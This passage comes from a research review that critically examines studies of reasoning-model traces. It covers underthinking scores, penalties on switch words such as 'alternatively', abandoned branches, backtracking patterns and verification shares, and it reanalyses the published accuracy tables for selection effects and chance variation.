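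Researchers have since looked for good ideas in failed runs without using a judge that knows the answer. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) tests for them by stopping an incorrect response at various points and estimating how often the same model would then give the right answer. For a small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a fair number of incorrect responses had at least one point where the estimate was high. But taking the highest of many noisy estimates exaggerates the result. A high estimate also means that the model could already answer at that point, rather than that it had a good idea it needed more time to develop.

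Puzzles allow a stricter test because a program can check every proposed solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that on easy puzzles, models often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, their traces contained no correct solution. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks which steps can still lead to a solution on tasks such as the 24 Game (making 24 from given numbers). It found a complete correct solution in a sixth to a third of failed runs, and models rarely returned to such a solution after leaving it. They returned to unfinished branches in a fifth to seven tenths of cases, depending on the task, and typically still reached the answer by that or another route. *ARBOR* concludes that underthinking in the original sense wastes tokens rather than reducing correctness.

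*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) located the point where each failed run went wrong and generated several new continuations from just before it. Some runs recovered and others did not, which suggests that both causes occur. A run counted as recovered if even one continuation was correct, which is a lenient standard.

All these studies start from failed runs, so they can't show how often a model that has the right answer goes on to lose it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) instead picked 379 points early in a small model's traces where an immediate answer would have been correct, without looking at how the runs ended. When the model kept reasoning from these points, it lost the correct answer in only 1% to 4% of cases. This model therefore seems to rarely lose a correct answer on MATH problems, even if such losses are common among failed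 runs. The study doesn't cover promising ideas that have yet to produce an answer.

### The underthinking score

From the judges' labels, Wang, Liu and colleagues computed a score for how much of each failed response came after the first correct thought:

score = (1/N) × Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ)

N is the number of incorrect responses, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i, and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If response i has no correct thought, T̂ᵢ equals Tᵢ and the response adds nothing to the score.

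In their worked example, QwQ started by recognising that the equations in a problem resembled those of two ellipses. The judges considered this thought correct, and it ended at token 411. QwQ then had 24 more thoughts and ended its response at token 7,681 with a guess. The score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946, so almost 95% of the response counts as wasted.

The score depends heavily on a single label. If the judges were wrong about the ellipses and no later thought was correct, the score would be 0. Judge errors can also produce a high average. If a response had ten useless thoughts of equal length, independent errors at the rate found in the validation would give it an expected score of about 0.52. The published scores range from 37% to 76%. The table gives them for QwQ and the final version of DeepSeek-R1. Its last column, calculated from the other two, counts every correct response as 0.

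| Test | Model | Accuracy | Score, failed responses | Score, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3% | 58.2 | 9.1 |
| MATH500, level 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5% | 65.4 | 4.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6% | 48.3 | 19.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 58.8 | 15.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7% | 65.0 | 34.6 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 37.0 | 9.9 |

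On the first two tests, DeepSeek-R1 is more accurate but has a worse score. This can happen because the score is averaged only over the problems a model fails. Suppose a model fails two problems with scores of 0.2 and 0.9, for an average of 0.55. If an improved version solves the first problem and responds to the second as before, its score worsens to 0.9. A stronger model's failures also tend to be on harder problems, where responses are longer and more text can follow the first thought that the judges approve.

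DeepSeek-R1 has the better score on AIME, and Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because it is better suited to that kind of problem. But its score of 37.0 is based on only eight failed responses. When they later generated 32 responses per problem, the average score over all responses was 14.6 at an accuracy of 73.8%, which implies an average of about 56 for the failed ones. Much of DeepSeek-R1's apparent advantage on AIME was therefore probably due to chance.

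### Penalising switch words

The team also intervened to discourage switching, which tests more directly whether it causes failure. Their method works on logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. It lowers the logits of switch words such as "alternatively" near the start of a thought:

new logit = old logit − α, for a switch word within the first β tokens of a thought

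All other logits stay the same. The team tried different values on 60 older AIME problems and chose α = 3 and β = 600. Subtracting 3 from a word's logit divides its odds by e³, or about 20. If "alternatively" had a 30% chance of being the next word, the penalty would reduce that to about 2%. The penalty ends after 600 tokens.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Accuracy with penalty | Switch words per response | Switch words with penalty |
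|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500 level 5 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all five cases. QwQ's gain of 5.8 points on AIME is unlikely to come from random sampling alone, but DeepSeek-R1's gain of one point could. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 72.4% when it was told to complete every idea.

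The largest gain, QwQ's on AIME, came with the smallest drop in switch words, 14%. In the other four cases, switch words fell by 45% to 65% and the gains were 0.6 to 2.7 points. This gives little support to the idea that less switching caused the gains, since larger drops should then generally have brought larger gains. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

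The underthinking score is also inconclusive. It fell from 40.6 to 35.8 for QwQ on AIME, but correct responses count as 0, so the score falls whenever accuracy rises. Dividing by the failure rate gives the average for incorrect responses, which was about 66 before the penalty and 64 after it. By this measure, the responses that still failed looked almost as wasteful as before.

*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty on three models with all 500 MATH-500 problems. Penalising only switch words changed accuracy by +1.2, +0.4 and −0.2 points. Penalising words that introduce checks, such as "wait", raised the smallest model's accuracy from 67.0% to 75.0%. However, these runs always chose the most probable token, which can trap small models in loops. With random sampling, the same model scored 79.9% without any penalty and 78.8% with the penalty on checking words. The eight-point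 gain may therefore have come from breaking loops.

Chen and colleagues also found that models with penalised words expressed more of their switches and checks in other ways, such as "another approach is", so a drop in the number of switch words overstates the drop in switching. They had also noticed that incorrect runs contained more thoughts of every type, including ordinary steps of calculation, than correct runs at the same difficulty level. This would be expected if failed runs were simply longer.

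Banning such words completely gives mixed results. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked words including "wait", "alternatively", "but" and "check". QwQ-32B-Preview's responses to AIME 2024 became 36% shorter, while its accuracy stayed at 42.0%. The milder penalty had raised accuracy by 5.8 points on the same model and test. Smaller Qwen3 models, trained by distillation, lost more than 12 points on the harder AIME 2025.

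Hwang and colleagues blocked the words they had found to be more likely in incorrect runs. Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. Blocking the words associated with correct runs lowered accuracy less, by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively. So a word can be a sign of failure and still be useful to the model. However, the list for QwQ-32B included "the", "in" and "if", and blocking those could harm any kind of writing. A third model, trained on only about 1,000 reasoning traces, improved slightly without the words linked to failure.

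One reason for the mixed results is that "wait" serves several purposes, so penalizing it suppresses useful and useless cases alike. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, changed features of a model's internal state that affect the probability of "wait". Depending on the feature, the model started again, recalled earlier knowledge, expressed uncertainty or double-checked its work. Only starting again resembles a change of approach. Hwang and colleagues similarly divide "waits" by whether they come before or after the largest jump in the probability of the right answer. Those before it often accompany rethinking, while those after it mostly introduce checks.

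Asking a model to reconsider can also help. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro requested a second response and added an instruction to reconsider, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, even though spontaneous changes of strategy were associated with failure. Some of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning rather than any change of strategy, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a general rule that models should change strategy less.

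### Returning to promising thoughts

A more selective method discourages a switch only when the current idea looks good. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a process reward model, a separate model trained to score steps of reasoning. When the reasoning model writes a phrase such as "alternatively", the process reward model rates the thought that came before the phrase. If the rating is above 0.7, the program deletes the switch and inserts a prompt to explore the idea further, up to three times per problem.

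The reported gains are much larger than those from the word penalty. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% under the penalty, and QwQ-32B's rose from 79.5% to 86.7%. Inserting the prompt at every switch, with the same limit of three, lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 18.9%, while selective prompting raised it to 36.7%. Taken at face value, these results mean that persisting with an idea helps only when the idea is good.

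But the gains nearly vanish when the threshold changes slightly. The table below shows accuracies on AIME 2024, with a single column for thresholds 0.69 and 0.71 because each model scored the same at both.

| Model | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.69 or 0.71 | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.0% | 30.0% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 43.3% | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76.7% | 70.0% | 69.7% |
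| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76.7% | 63.3% | 72.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.7% | 73.3% | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0.68, and all five models do best at exactly 0.70. At the neighbouring thresholds, three of the models do worse than with no intervention. Moving the threshold by 0.01 should affect only the few thoughts rated within that narrow range, so it is hard to see how it could change accuracy by 7 to 23 points. More likely, chance variation is large and 0.70 happened to do well on the test problems.

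The scores support this. Zhang and colleagues describe them as averages over 32 responses per problem, but every accuracy at the four thresholds equals a whole number of problems out of 30. Scoring one response per problem would always produce such values, while averaging over 32 rarely would. With one response per problem, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of up to 9 points, almost as large as the 1.5B model's gain.

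Even if the gain were repeatable, its cause would still be unclear. The scorer has 7 billion parameters and specialises in judging mathematics, so its scores may give a 1.5-billion-parameter model information it lacks about which ideas are right. Researchers could separate this effect from the benefit of persistence by returning the model to the same highly rated thoughts and inserting a neutral sentence instead of the encouragement. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come from returning to a good idea, not from the instruction to stay with it.

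## Backtracking and abandoned branches

When a model abandons an idea, the idea stays in its trace, and the model computes every later token from text that includes it. A dead end could therefore cause errors later, even if the model was right to abandon it. Feng and colleagues found that among runs on the same question, those with a larger share of abandoned steps are less often correct, and they concluded that the abandoned steps partly cause the errors. The correlation is well supported, but the causal conclusion needs a control that they did not run.

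### Ten models compared within questions

Feng and colleagues drew 50 questions from each of the six difficulty levels of HARP, a collection of 5,409 American mathematics competition problems, and added all the science questions in GPQA Diamond. They tested ten models: DeepSeek-R1, two models distilled from it, three Qwen3 models, two GPT-OSS models, Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 16 times per question, producing 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces per model.

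For each trace they computed the length, the review ratio and the failed-step fraction, the share of steps in a graph of the trace that the model abandoned. The domino trace, for example, could become a graph of eight steps:

| Step | Builds on | Abandoned? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The problem | | No |
| 2. No flat dominoes: 1 tiling | 1 | Yes |
| 3. Two flat dominoes: 9 tilings | 2 | Yes |
| 4. Four flat dominoes: too many cases | 3 | Yes |
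| 5. Left edge: each count is the sum of the previous two | 1 | No |
| 6. The counts up to 89 | 5 | No |
| 7. Check on the 2-by-3 board | 6 | No |
| 8. The answer, 89 | 6, 7 | No |

The failed-step fraction is 3/8, or 0.375. A run that started with the left edge would score 0.

Among runs on the same question, those with a lower failed-step fraction were significantly more accurate for all ten models on both datasets. Shorter runs and runs with a lower review ratio were also more accurate for most models, although Claude 3.7 did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. Review includes both useful checks and restatement, and the mix may differ between models. A regression with a separate intercept for each question gave associations in the same directions.

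The mix of sampling temperatures can't explain the result for Claude, because all its runs used a temperature of 1.0.

On HARP, the correlations were most consistently significant at levels 4 to 6. On easier questions the results were mixed, and some of the DeepSeek models did better with longer traces or more review. Feng and colleagues suggest that an easy question can be solved in many ways, so the choice of method matters less. Small samples may also contribute to the mixed results, because a correlation of the same strength is harder to detect with fewer runs. The analysis drops questions on which all 16 runs are correct, which removes so many easy questions that level 1 had fewer than 100 runs left.

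They also propose that abandoned branches explain why length and review predict errors, since a dead end adds both. This is plausible, but each of their regressions contains only one feature. Testing it would require putting all three in the same regression to see whether length and review still predicted errors.

Another of their graph measures is the length of the shortest chain of steps from the problem to the answer, which is three links in the domino graph (1 to 5 to 6 to 8). For nearly all the models, mathematics runs were more often correct when this chain was longer, which suggests that correct runs are not simply shorter. A run in which the model gives up and guesses might have a very short chain.

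### Choosing one run out of 64

Feng and colleagues tested the failed-step fraction by generating 64 runs for each question in AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond and keeping the run with the lowest fraction. On AIME, this raised accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice. It also helped every model on GPQA Diamond. Choosing by length or review ratio usually helped less. Because the test selects among finished runs, it measures how well the fraction predicts correctness but doesn't show whether failed steps cause errors.

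AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 5 to 13 points is about 1.5 to 4 problems. The published error bars come from resampling the 64 runs, not the problems, so they don't show how much the gain might differ in another year's competition. The comparison also leaves out majority voting, which picks the most common answer among the 64 runs and needs no graphs.

When the researchers repeated the test on 180 other HARP questions, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek-R1 improved much as before, but Qwen's accuracy fell to zero when they chose its shortest run or the one with the least review. They suspect that Qwen had seen these problems in training, but a model that remembered an answer should produce short, correct traces. Broken outputs seem at least as likely an explanation, since an almost empty trace would be the shortest and contain no review. If 5% of runs broke in this way, 96% of questions would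 have at least one broken run among their 64, so choosing the shortest run would usually select a broken one.

### Deleting an abandoned branch

The other test changed the traces. Feng and colleagues took 80 incorrect DeepSeek-R1 runs and 160 incorrect GPT-OSS-120B runs on HARP, and had Claude mark where each failed branch began. They cut each trace at two points, the end of its first failed branch and the end of its last. The model then continued from three versions of the cut text: one with the branch intact, one with it deleted, and one with a short summary in its place. In the domino trace, deletion would remove steps 2 to 4. The model continued each version eight times, for a total of 11,520 continuations. The table gives the share that reached the right answer.

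| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised the success rate by 8 to 14 points in all four cases. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch continues to bias the model's reasoning after the model abandons it.

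The experiment does show that these particular branches left the models worse off than a fresh start from the same point. But every branch came from a run that went on to fail, and that selection alone can make deletion look helpful. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at some point in a trace, and then tries an idea and abandons it. Half of such attempts teach it something and raise the chance to 70%. The other half mislead it and lower the chance to 30%. On average, abandoned attempts make no difference. Here is what deleting them would do in 1,000 runs:

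| | Runs with a helpful attempt | Runs with a misleading attempt | Average chance, attempt kept | Average chance, attempt deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 150 | 350 | 42% | 50% |
| Correct runs | 350 | 150 | 58% | 50% |
| All runs | 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |

An experimenter who edited only the failed runs would see an 8-point gain, about what DeepSeek-R1 gained at the first branch, but would miss the 8-point drop that the same edit would cause in the correct runs.

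How much of the real gain selection could explain depends on how much the effects of branches vary. Suppose branches make no difference on average, p is the chance of success before a branch, and V is the variance of the chance after it. Looking only at failed runs then lowers the average chance after the branch by V/(1 − p). For selection to explain DeepSeek-R1's whole gain, the chance after the branch would need a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points at the first branch and about 33 at the last. These are large effects, so selection may not explain everything. They are more plausible near the end of a trace, where one mistake can nearly decide the outcome.

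To settle this, researchers would have to choose the branches without knowing how the run ends. They could stop each run as soon as it abandons a branch, then generate continuations with and without the branch. If deletion still raised the success rate, abandoned branches would be harmful on average. An easier version would make the same edits to runs that ended correctly.

Another control would be to delete a passage of similar length that the model had not abandoned. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, some failed runs recovered when the model continued from the last valid step, so going back might help regardless of what the deleted text contains.

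The table also gives some reason to doubt that the harm lasts. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 23.8% of the time when the last failed branch was deleted but the earlier ones remained, slightly more than the 20.9% just after the first failed branch. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two rates were nearly equal, at 27.3% and 28.1%. If each failed branch did lasting damage, the success rate should fall as branches accumulate, unless useful steps in between make up for it.

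For DeepSeek-R1, replacing a failed branch with a summary worked almost as well as deleting it. Including the summary apparently did little harm, while including the full text did more, which fits the idea that long failed branches bias the model. For GPT-OSS-120B, however, summarizing the first branch gained only 1.5 points, compared with 8.4 for deleting it.

### Dead branches and viable ones

A high failed-step fraction can mean that a model tried many bad approaches or that it abandoned good ones. *ARBOR* distinguishes these cases by tracking whether each step can still lead to a solution. In its Qwen3-8B runs, half of the switches marked by words such as "alternatively" left a branch that could no longer lead to a solution, and the other half left one that still could.

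The researchers also measured how many tokens went to steps that the final answer did not depend on. This is close to a failed-step fraction weighted by length.

| Task | Correct runs | Incorrect runs |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic (deducing who lives in which house) | 38% | 52% |
| 24 Game | 64% | 82% |
| PlanBench (planning, for example stacking blocks) | 86% | 93% |
| All three together | 62% | 91% |

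Such steps made up a larger share of incorrect runs than of correct ones in every task, as Feng and colleagues would predict. The pooled gap of 29 points is larger than the gap in any single task because nearly all the wrong answers come from PlanBench, where the share is high even in correct runs. The single-task figures still compare different questions, so difficulty may explain part of those gaps too.

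*ARBOR* does compare runs on the same problem for abandoned viable branches. Across 785 problems with both correct and incorrect runs, the odds of a wrong answer were 0.83 times as high when a run had abandoned a viable branch (95% interval 0.69 to 1.02), so there is no sign that abandoning viable branches caused errors. However, human annotators confirmed only 32% of the abandonments they reviewed, and such labelling errors tend to pull an odds ratio towards 1.

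Runs containing a step that was invalid given the model's own results had 4.57 times the odds of a wrong answer. Part of this association is guaranteed, because valid steps from a correct reading of the puzzle cannot produce a wrong solution. Still, in the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers depended on such a step, compared with 1% of correct ones. The failed-step fraction does not count these steps if the model never abandons them.

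If failed branches keep influencing a model after it abandons them, the model might return to them repeatedly. In the 24 Game, incorrect runs returned to dead branches a median of ten times, compared with twice for correct runs. On PlanBench, the medians were ten and four. These returns accounted for only about 16% of the tokens spent in dead branches, so most of those tokens went to exploring a dead end for the first time. Any lasting influence would have to work mainly in some other way, for example by steering the model towards similar ideas.

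### When backtracks occur

*The Shape of Overthinking* investigated whether it matters if backtracks are scattered throughout a trace or bunched near the end, using 100 Qwen3-8B traces for each of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored its confidence that each line was a backtrack. The researchers treated this score as a measure of severity and counted a line as a backtrack if it reached a chosen threshold, but they did not check the scores against human labels. Above 40, higher scores were not a stronger sign of failure. Traces with wrong answers supplied about 55% of the sampled lines scored 40 to 50 and about the same share of those scored 70 to 80.

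A burst is a chain of backtracks in which each starts no more than 500 words after the one before. Suppose a trace has backtracks at words 1,200, 4,000, 4,300, 4,700, 9,000 and 9,450. The first stands alone. The next three form one burst, even though 4,000 and 4,700 are more than 500 words apart, because 4,300 links them. The last two form another. The trace has two bursts of at least two backtracks, which contain five of its six backtracks.

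On AIME 2024, at thresholds of 50 and 60, the first backtrack typically came about 2,500 words into a correct run and 3,500 words into a wrong one. Between 77% and 80% of correct runs backtracked at all, compared with 98% to 99% of wrong runs. The researchers infer that early repair is compatible with success and that backtracking that persists later is a sign of failure.

Length alone could produce most of this 1,000-word difference, since a run that finishes after 3,000 words cannot have its first backtrack at word 5,000. As an illustration, assume that correct and wrong runs both backtrack at random, once every 4,000 words on average, and have the median lengths in the data, 5,752 and 14,898 words. Then 76% of correct runs and 98% of wrong ones would contain a backtrack. The median position of the first backtrack would be about word 1,900 in correct runs and 2,700 in wrong ones.

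Feng and colleagues found little or no correlation within questions between correctness and how deep in the graph the first failed step came. Graph depth isn't the same measure of timing as word count, but their result doesn't support the idea that early backtracks are a good sign.

The number of bursts also depends on length. At a threshold of 20, correct runs on AIME 2024 averaged 1.9 bursts of two or more and wrong runs averaged 4.8, or 2.5 times as many. But wrong runs were 2.6 times as long, so they had about the same number of bursts per word. Wrong runs had more bursts in all twelve combinations of models and datasets, but in eleven of them the gap in length was proportionally larger than the gap in bursts. At a threshold of 50, that was true of seven. The comparison is rough because the published lengths are medians and the burst counts are means. It suggests that severe backtracks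 may sometimes cluster more in wrong runs, but that much of the reported difference in bursts is due to length.

The late backtracks are harder to attribute to length, because the researchers divided each trace into twenty equal parts and compared matching parts. At thresholds of 20 to 40 on AIME 2024, backtracks made up 4% to 5% of the lines in the last part of correct runs and 21% to 25% in wrong runs. But late backtracking could simply show that the search is unfinished. A correct run usually stops because the model has an answer it accepts, so its last lines may restate the solution. A model that hasn't found such an answer may still be searching when it guesses or runs out of tokens.

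### Length limits and early exit

These averages combine all the problems, and hard problems supply most of the wrong runs. With 100 runs per problem, it would have been easy to compare runs of the same problem directly, but *The Shape of Overthinking* doesn't report that comparison. Its tests of filters offer indirect evidence. Each filter discards some runs, and the table shows the accuracy of the rest. Two of the filters are classifiers trained on backtracks in other problems' traces, one using measures of bursts and the other using only the number of backtracks.

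| Filter | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Runs discarded (2024, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 64.5% | 0%, 0% |
| At most 12,000 words | 80.6% | 71.7% | 30%, 39% |
| At most 10,000 words | 82.9% | 68.0% | 39%, 50% |
| At most 8,000 words | 71.9% | 54.4% | 50%, 62% |
| At most 2,000 words | 10.0% | 6.7% | 99.8% over both years |
| Measures of bursts | 77.8% | 68.0% | 47%, 56% |
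| Number of backtracks | 79.2% | 69.4% | 44%, 53% |

Very short runs were probably nearly always correct, even though the row for 2,000 words lists accuracies of only 10.0% and 6.7%. Only about 12 of the 6,000 runs were that short, and the two percentages match three and two problems out of 30. Averaging accuracy over problems would produce these values if a problem scored 0 whenever the filter removed all its runs. If so, the few short runs were all correct and came from five problems.

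If the accuracies are averages of this kind, every problem has equal weight, and losing all the runs on a problem can only lower the average. A filter can then raise accuracy only if, on some problems, the runs it keeps are more accurate than the ones it discards. The gains from milder limits would therefore be evidence about differences between runs on the same problem. The 12,000-word limit raised accuracy by about 7 points in both years, which agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that shorter runs on a question tend to be better. The amount of backtracking also predicts failure among runs on the same question. Measures of bursts predicted failure slightly less well than a plain count did, so clustering seems to add little.

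The paper also proposes a rule for stopping runs early. At 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 or 12,000 words, a classifier estimates the chance of failure from the backtracks so far, including how often they occur, how they cluster and where the first severe one came. The rule stops the run if that chance is high enough, but at 2,000 words the run must also have at least two backtracks. The table compares this rule with a word limit and with a classifier that uses only the rate of backtracking. Each cell gives accuracy on AIME 2024, then AIME 2025.

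| Checkpoint | Word limit | Early-exit rule | Rate of backtracking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | 10.0%, 6.7% | 73.5%, 64.5% | 73.4%, 64.5% |
| 5,000 words | 45.7%, 35.9% | 68.2%, 60.2% | 71.4%, 61.6% |
| 8,000 words | 71.9%, 54.4% | 73.9%, 64.1% | 76.0%, 64.4% |
| 12,000 words | 80.6%, 71.7% | 79.4%, 69.3% | 79.1%, 69.4% |

The word limit is easy to beat at 2,000 and 5,000 words, where *The Shape of Overthinking* emphasises the rule's large advantage, because the limit leaves most problems with no runs. Without any filter, accuracy was 73.2% and 64.5%. At 2,000 words the rule stopped 22% and 27% of runs and left accuracy almost unchanged, as we would expect from stopping runs at random. At 5,000 words it made accuracy worse. The rule was clearly better than no filter only at 12,000 words, where the word limit did slightly better still. Backtracking in the first few thousand words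 therefore does little to predict which AIME runs will fail, at least for this model and these features.

### Graphs of checked claims

The graphs that Claude drew for Feng and colleagues record which steps a model abandoned, but not which were true. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues built graphs whose claims a program could check. They used Tents, a puzzle in which the solver places tents beside trees on a grid to match a count for each row and column. Each node is a claim, such as "row 2, column 3 is a tent", and each arrow leads from a premise to a conclusion. Language models extracted the claims and arrows, and a program compared the claims with the puzzle's solution.

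Their main analysis covers 85 traces in which DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 or Qwen3-235B solved the puzzle. One measure is the share of claims that belong to the solution or lead to it. Another, called reasoning-flow efficiency, describes how narrowly the reasoning concentrates:

η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|)

|V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C*| is the smallest number needed to state the solution. To find H, the researchers put equal weight on every claim that has no premise, pass the weight along the arrows and add up how much goes through each claim. H is the entropy of the result, a measure of how widely the weight spreads. If it spreads evenly over all the claims, H equals log|V| and η is 0. If it falls evenly on just |C*| claims, η is 1. For a graph of 100 claims with a solution of 10, weight spread as widely as an even spread over 50 claims gives η = log 2 / log 10,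 or about 0.30.

Efficiency had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05). Longer traces contained more checking relative to the claims that supported the solution (a correlation of 0.53), so on puzzles that the models solved, the extra tokens went largely into verification.

Efficiency correlated only moderately (0.37) with the share of a trace's claims that were true. The number of claims correlated more strongly (−0.67), which Berdoz and colleagues attribute to difficulty, because harder puzzles need larger graphs. But among puzzles with the same grid size, traces with more tokens also had a lower share of true claims, with correlations from −0.32 to −0.77. Grid size therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern, though puzzles of the same size can still differ in difficulty.

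They also compared ten failed traces with 35 correct ones at matched grid sizes.

| | Correct | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the graph | 168 | 256 |
| Share of claims that support the solution | 43% | 33% |
| Share of checked claims that are true | 90% | 78% |
| Relative depth of the first false claim | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Efficiency (η) | 0.127 | 0.055 |

Multiplying the averages gives about 72 supporting claims in a correct trace and 84 in a failed one. The larger difference is in the other claims, with about 170 in the failed traces and roughly 100 in the correct ones. This is the same pattern as a higher failed-step fraction, although a step is defined differently here. However, the comparison includes only ten failures, and it matches traces by grid size rather than by individual puzzle.

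The arrows are also less reliable than the claims. When the researchers checked 200 deductions by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the errors were missing premises. A missing arrow can cut a useful claim off from the solution, so the true shares of supporting claims may be higher than those in the table.

False claims came earlier in failed traces, whereas Feng and colleagues found that the position of the first abandoned step hardly mattered. These results are compatible because a model can abandon a sound idea early without harming its final answer, and it can also build a whole solution on an early mistake without ever backtracking.

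## Verification, planning and exploration

The evidence on checking seems contradictory. Feng and colleagues found that correct runs usually have a lower review ratio than incorrect runs on the same question. Li and colleagues, who labelled traces with ThinkARM, found that correct answers are associated with a larger share of verification, and the HorizonMath results suggest the same. Reconciling these findings requires knowing how much models check, when they do it and how often a check corrects an error.

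### How reasoning models divide their tokens

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on olympiad-level problems but could label full traces only for the seven open reasoning models. The others were five ordinary models and three closed reasoning models whose traces are hidden. The table gives the percentage of tokens in five of the eight categories.

| Model | Analyze | Plan | Implement | Explore | Verify | Average tokens |
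|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8 | 5.7 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 9,250 |
| QwQ-32B | 24.5 | 6.3 | 35.7 | 14.0 | 11.1 | 12,504 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6 | 7.8 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 12,931 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0 | 6.8 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2,649 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 13.0 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 690 |

The seven reasoning models used 9% to 14% of their tokens for exploration and 9% to 12% for verification. The five ordinary models used less than 3% for exploration and less than 5% for verification. Qwen3-32B wrote five times as much text with reasoning on as with it off, but 15 times as much verification and more than 50 times as much exploration. The share of tokens used for planning did not distinguish the two groups. It was higher in two of the ordinary models than in any reasoning model, and in the other three it was within the reasoning models' range.

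Li and colleagues divided every trace into 25 equal parts to see where each activity occurs. Reading, planning and exploration are concentrated early, calculation peaks in the middle, and verification rises steadily towards the end.

### A regression on correctness

For their case study on correctness, Li and colleagues took 500 traces from five of the open reasoning models. They described each trace by its length, its eight category shares and 64 counts of how often one category directly follows another. They then fitted a logistic regression:

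P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Its coefficient w is the change in the log-odds of a correct answer when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The lasso fitting procedure adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. An arrow in the table means "followed directly by".

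| Feature | Coefficient | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Explore → Monitor | +0.41 | 1.51 |
| Explore → Analyze | +0.31 | 1.36 |
| Answer → Verify | +0.22 | 1.25 |
| Verification share | +0.21 | 1.23 |
| Planning share | +0.10 | 1.11 |
| Total length | −0.36 | 0.70 |
| Explore → Answer | −0.41 | 0.66 |
| Explore → Verify | −0.45 | 0.64 |
| Exploration share | −0.54 | 0.58 |

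Li and colleagues conclude that exploration is a critical branching point. In correct traces, the model more often follows a tentative idea by commenting on its progress or resuming its analysis. In incorrect traces, it more often goes straight to an answer or checks the idea before developing it into a definite hypothesis.

Based on the labelling guidebook, some coefficients may have simpler explanations. Monitor covers short interjections such as "Hmm" and "Wait", so the largest positive coefficient may reflect little more than a pause after an idea. The examples of Verify include "But this seems to contradict...", so a guess followed by its refutation counts as Explore → Verify. A run with many bad guesses would contain many of these transitions even if every check came at the right time. Explore → Answer is easier to interpret because it fits a model that runs out of ideas and submits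 a guess.

The coefficients are also uncertain. The lasso kept 50 features for 500 traces, and Li and colleagues report no margins of error. When features overlap as much as these do, the lasso can keep one and drop another almost arbitrarily. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the regression can't compare a model's correct and incorrect runs on the same problem. Hard problems could produce both more exploration and more wrong answers.

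### Checks after the first answer

A verification share doesn't measure whether the checks worked. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this in 3,427 runs from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to list every line in each trace that stated a possible final answer or was one trivial step away from it. They call the text between one such answer and the next a reflection, and classify it by what happened to the answer.

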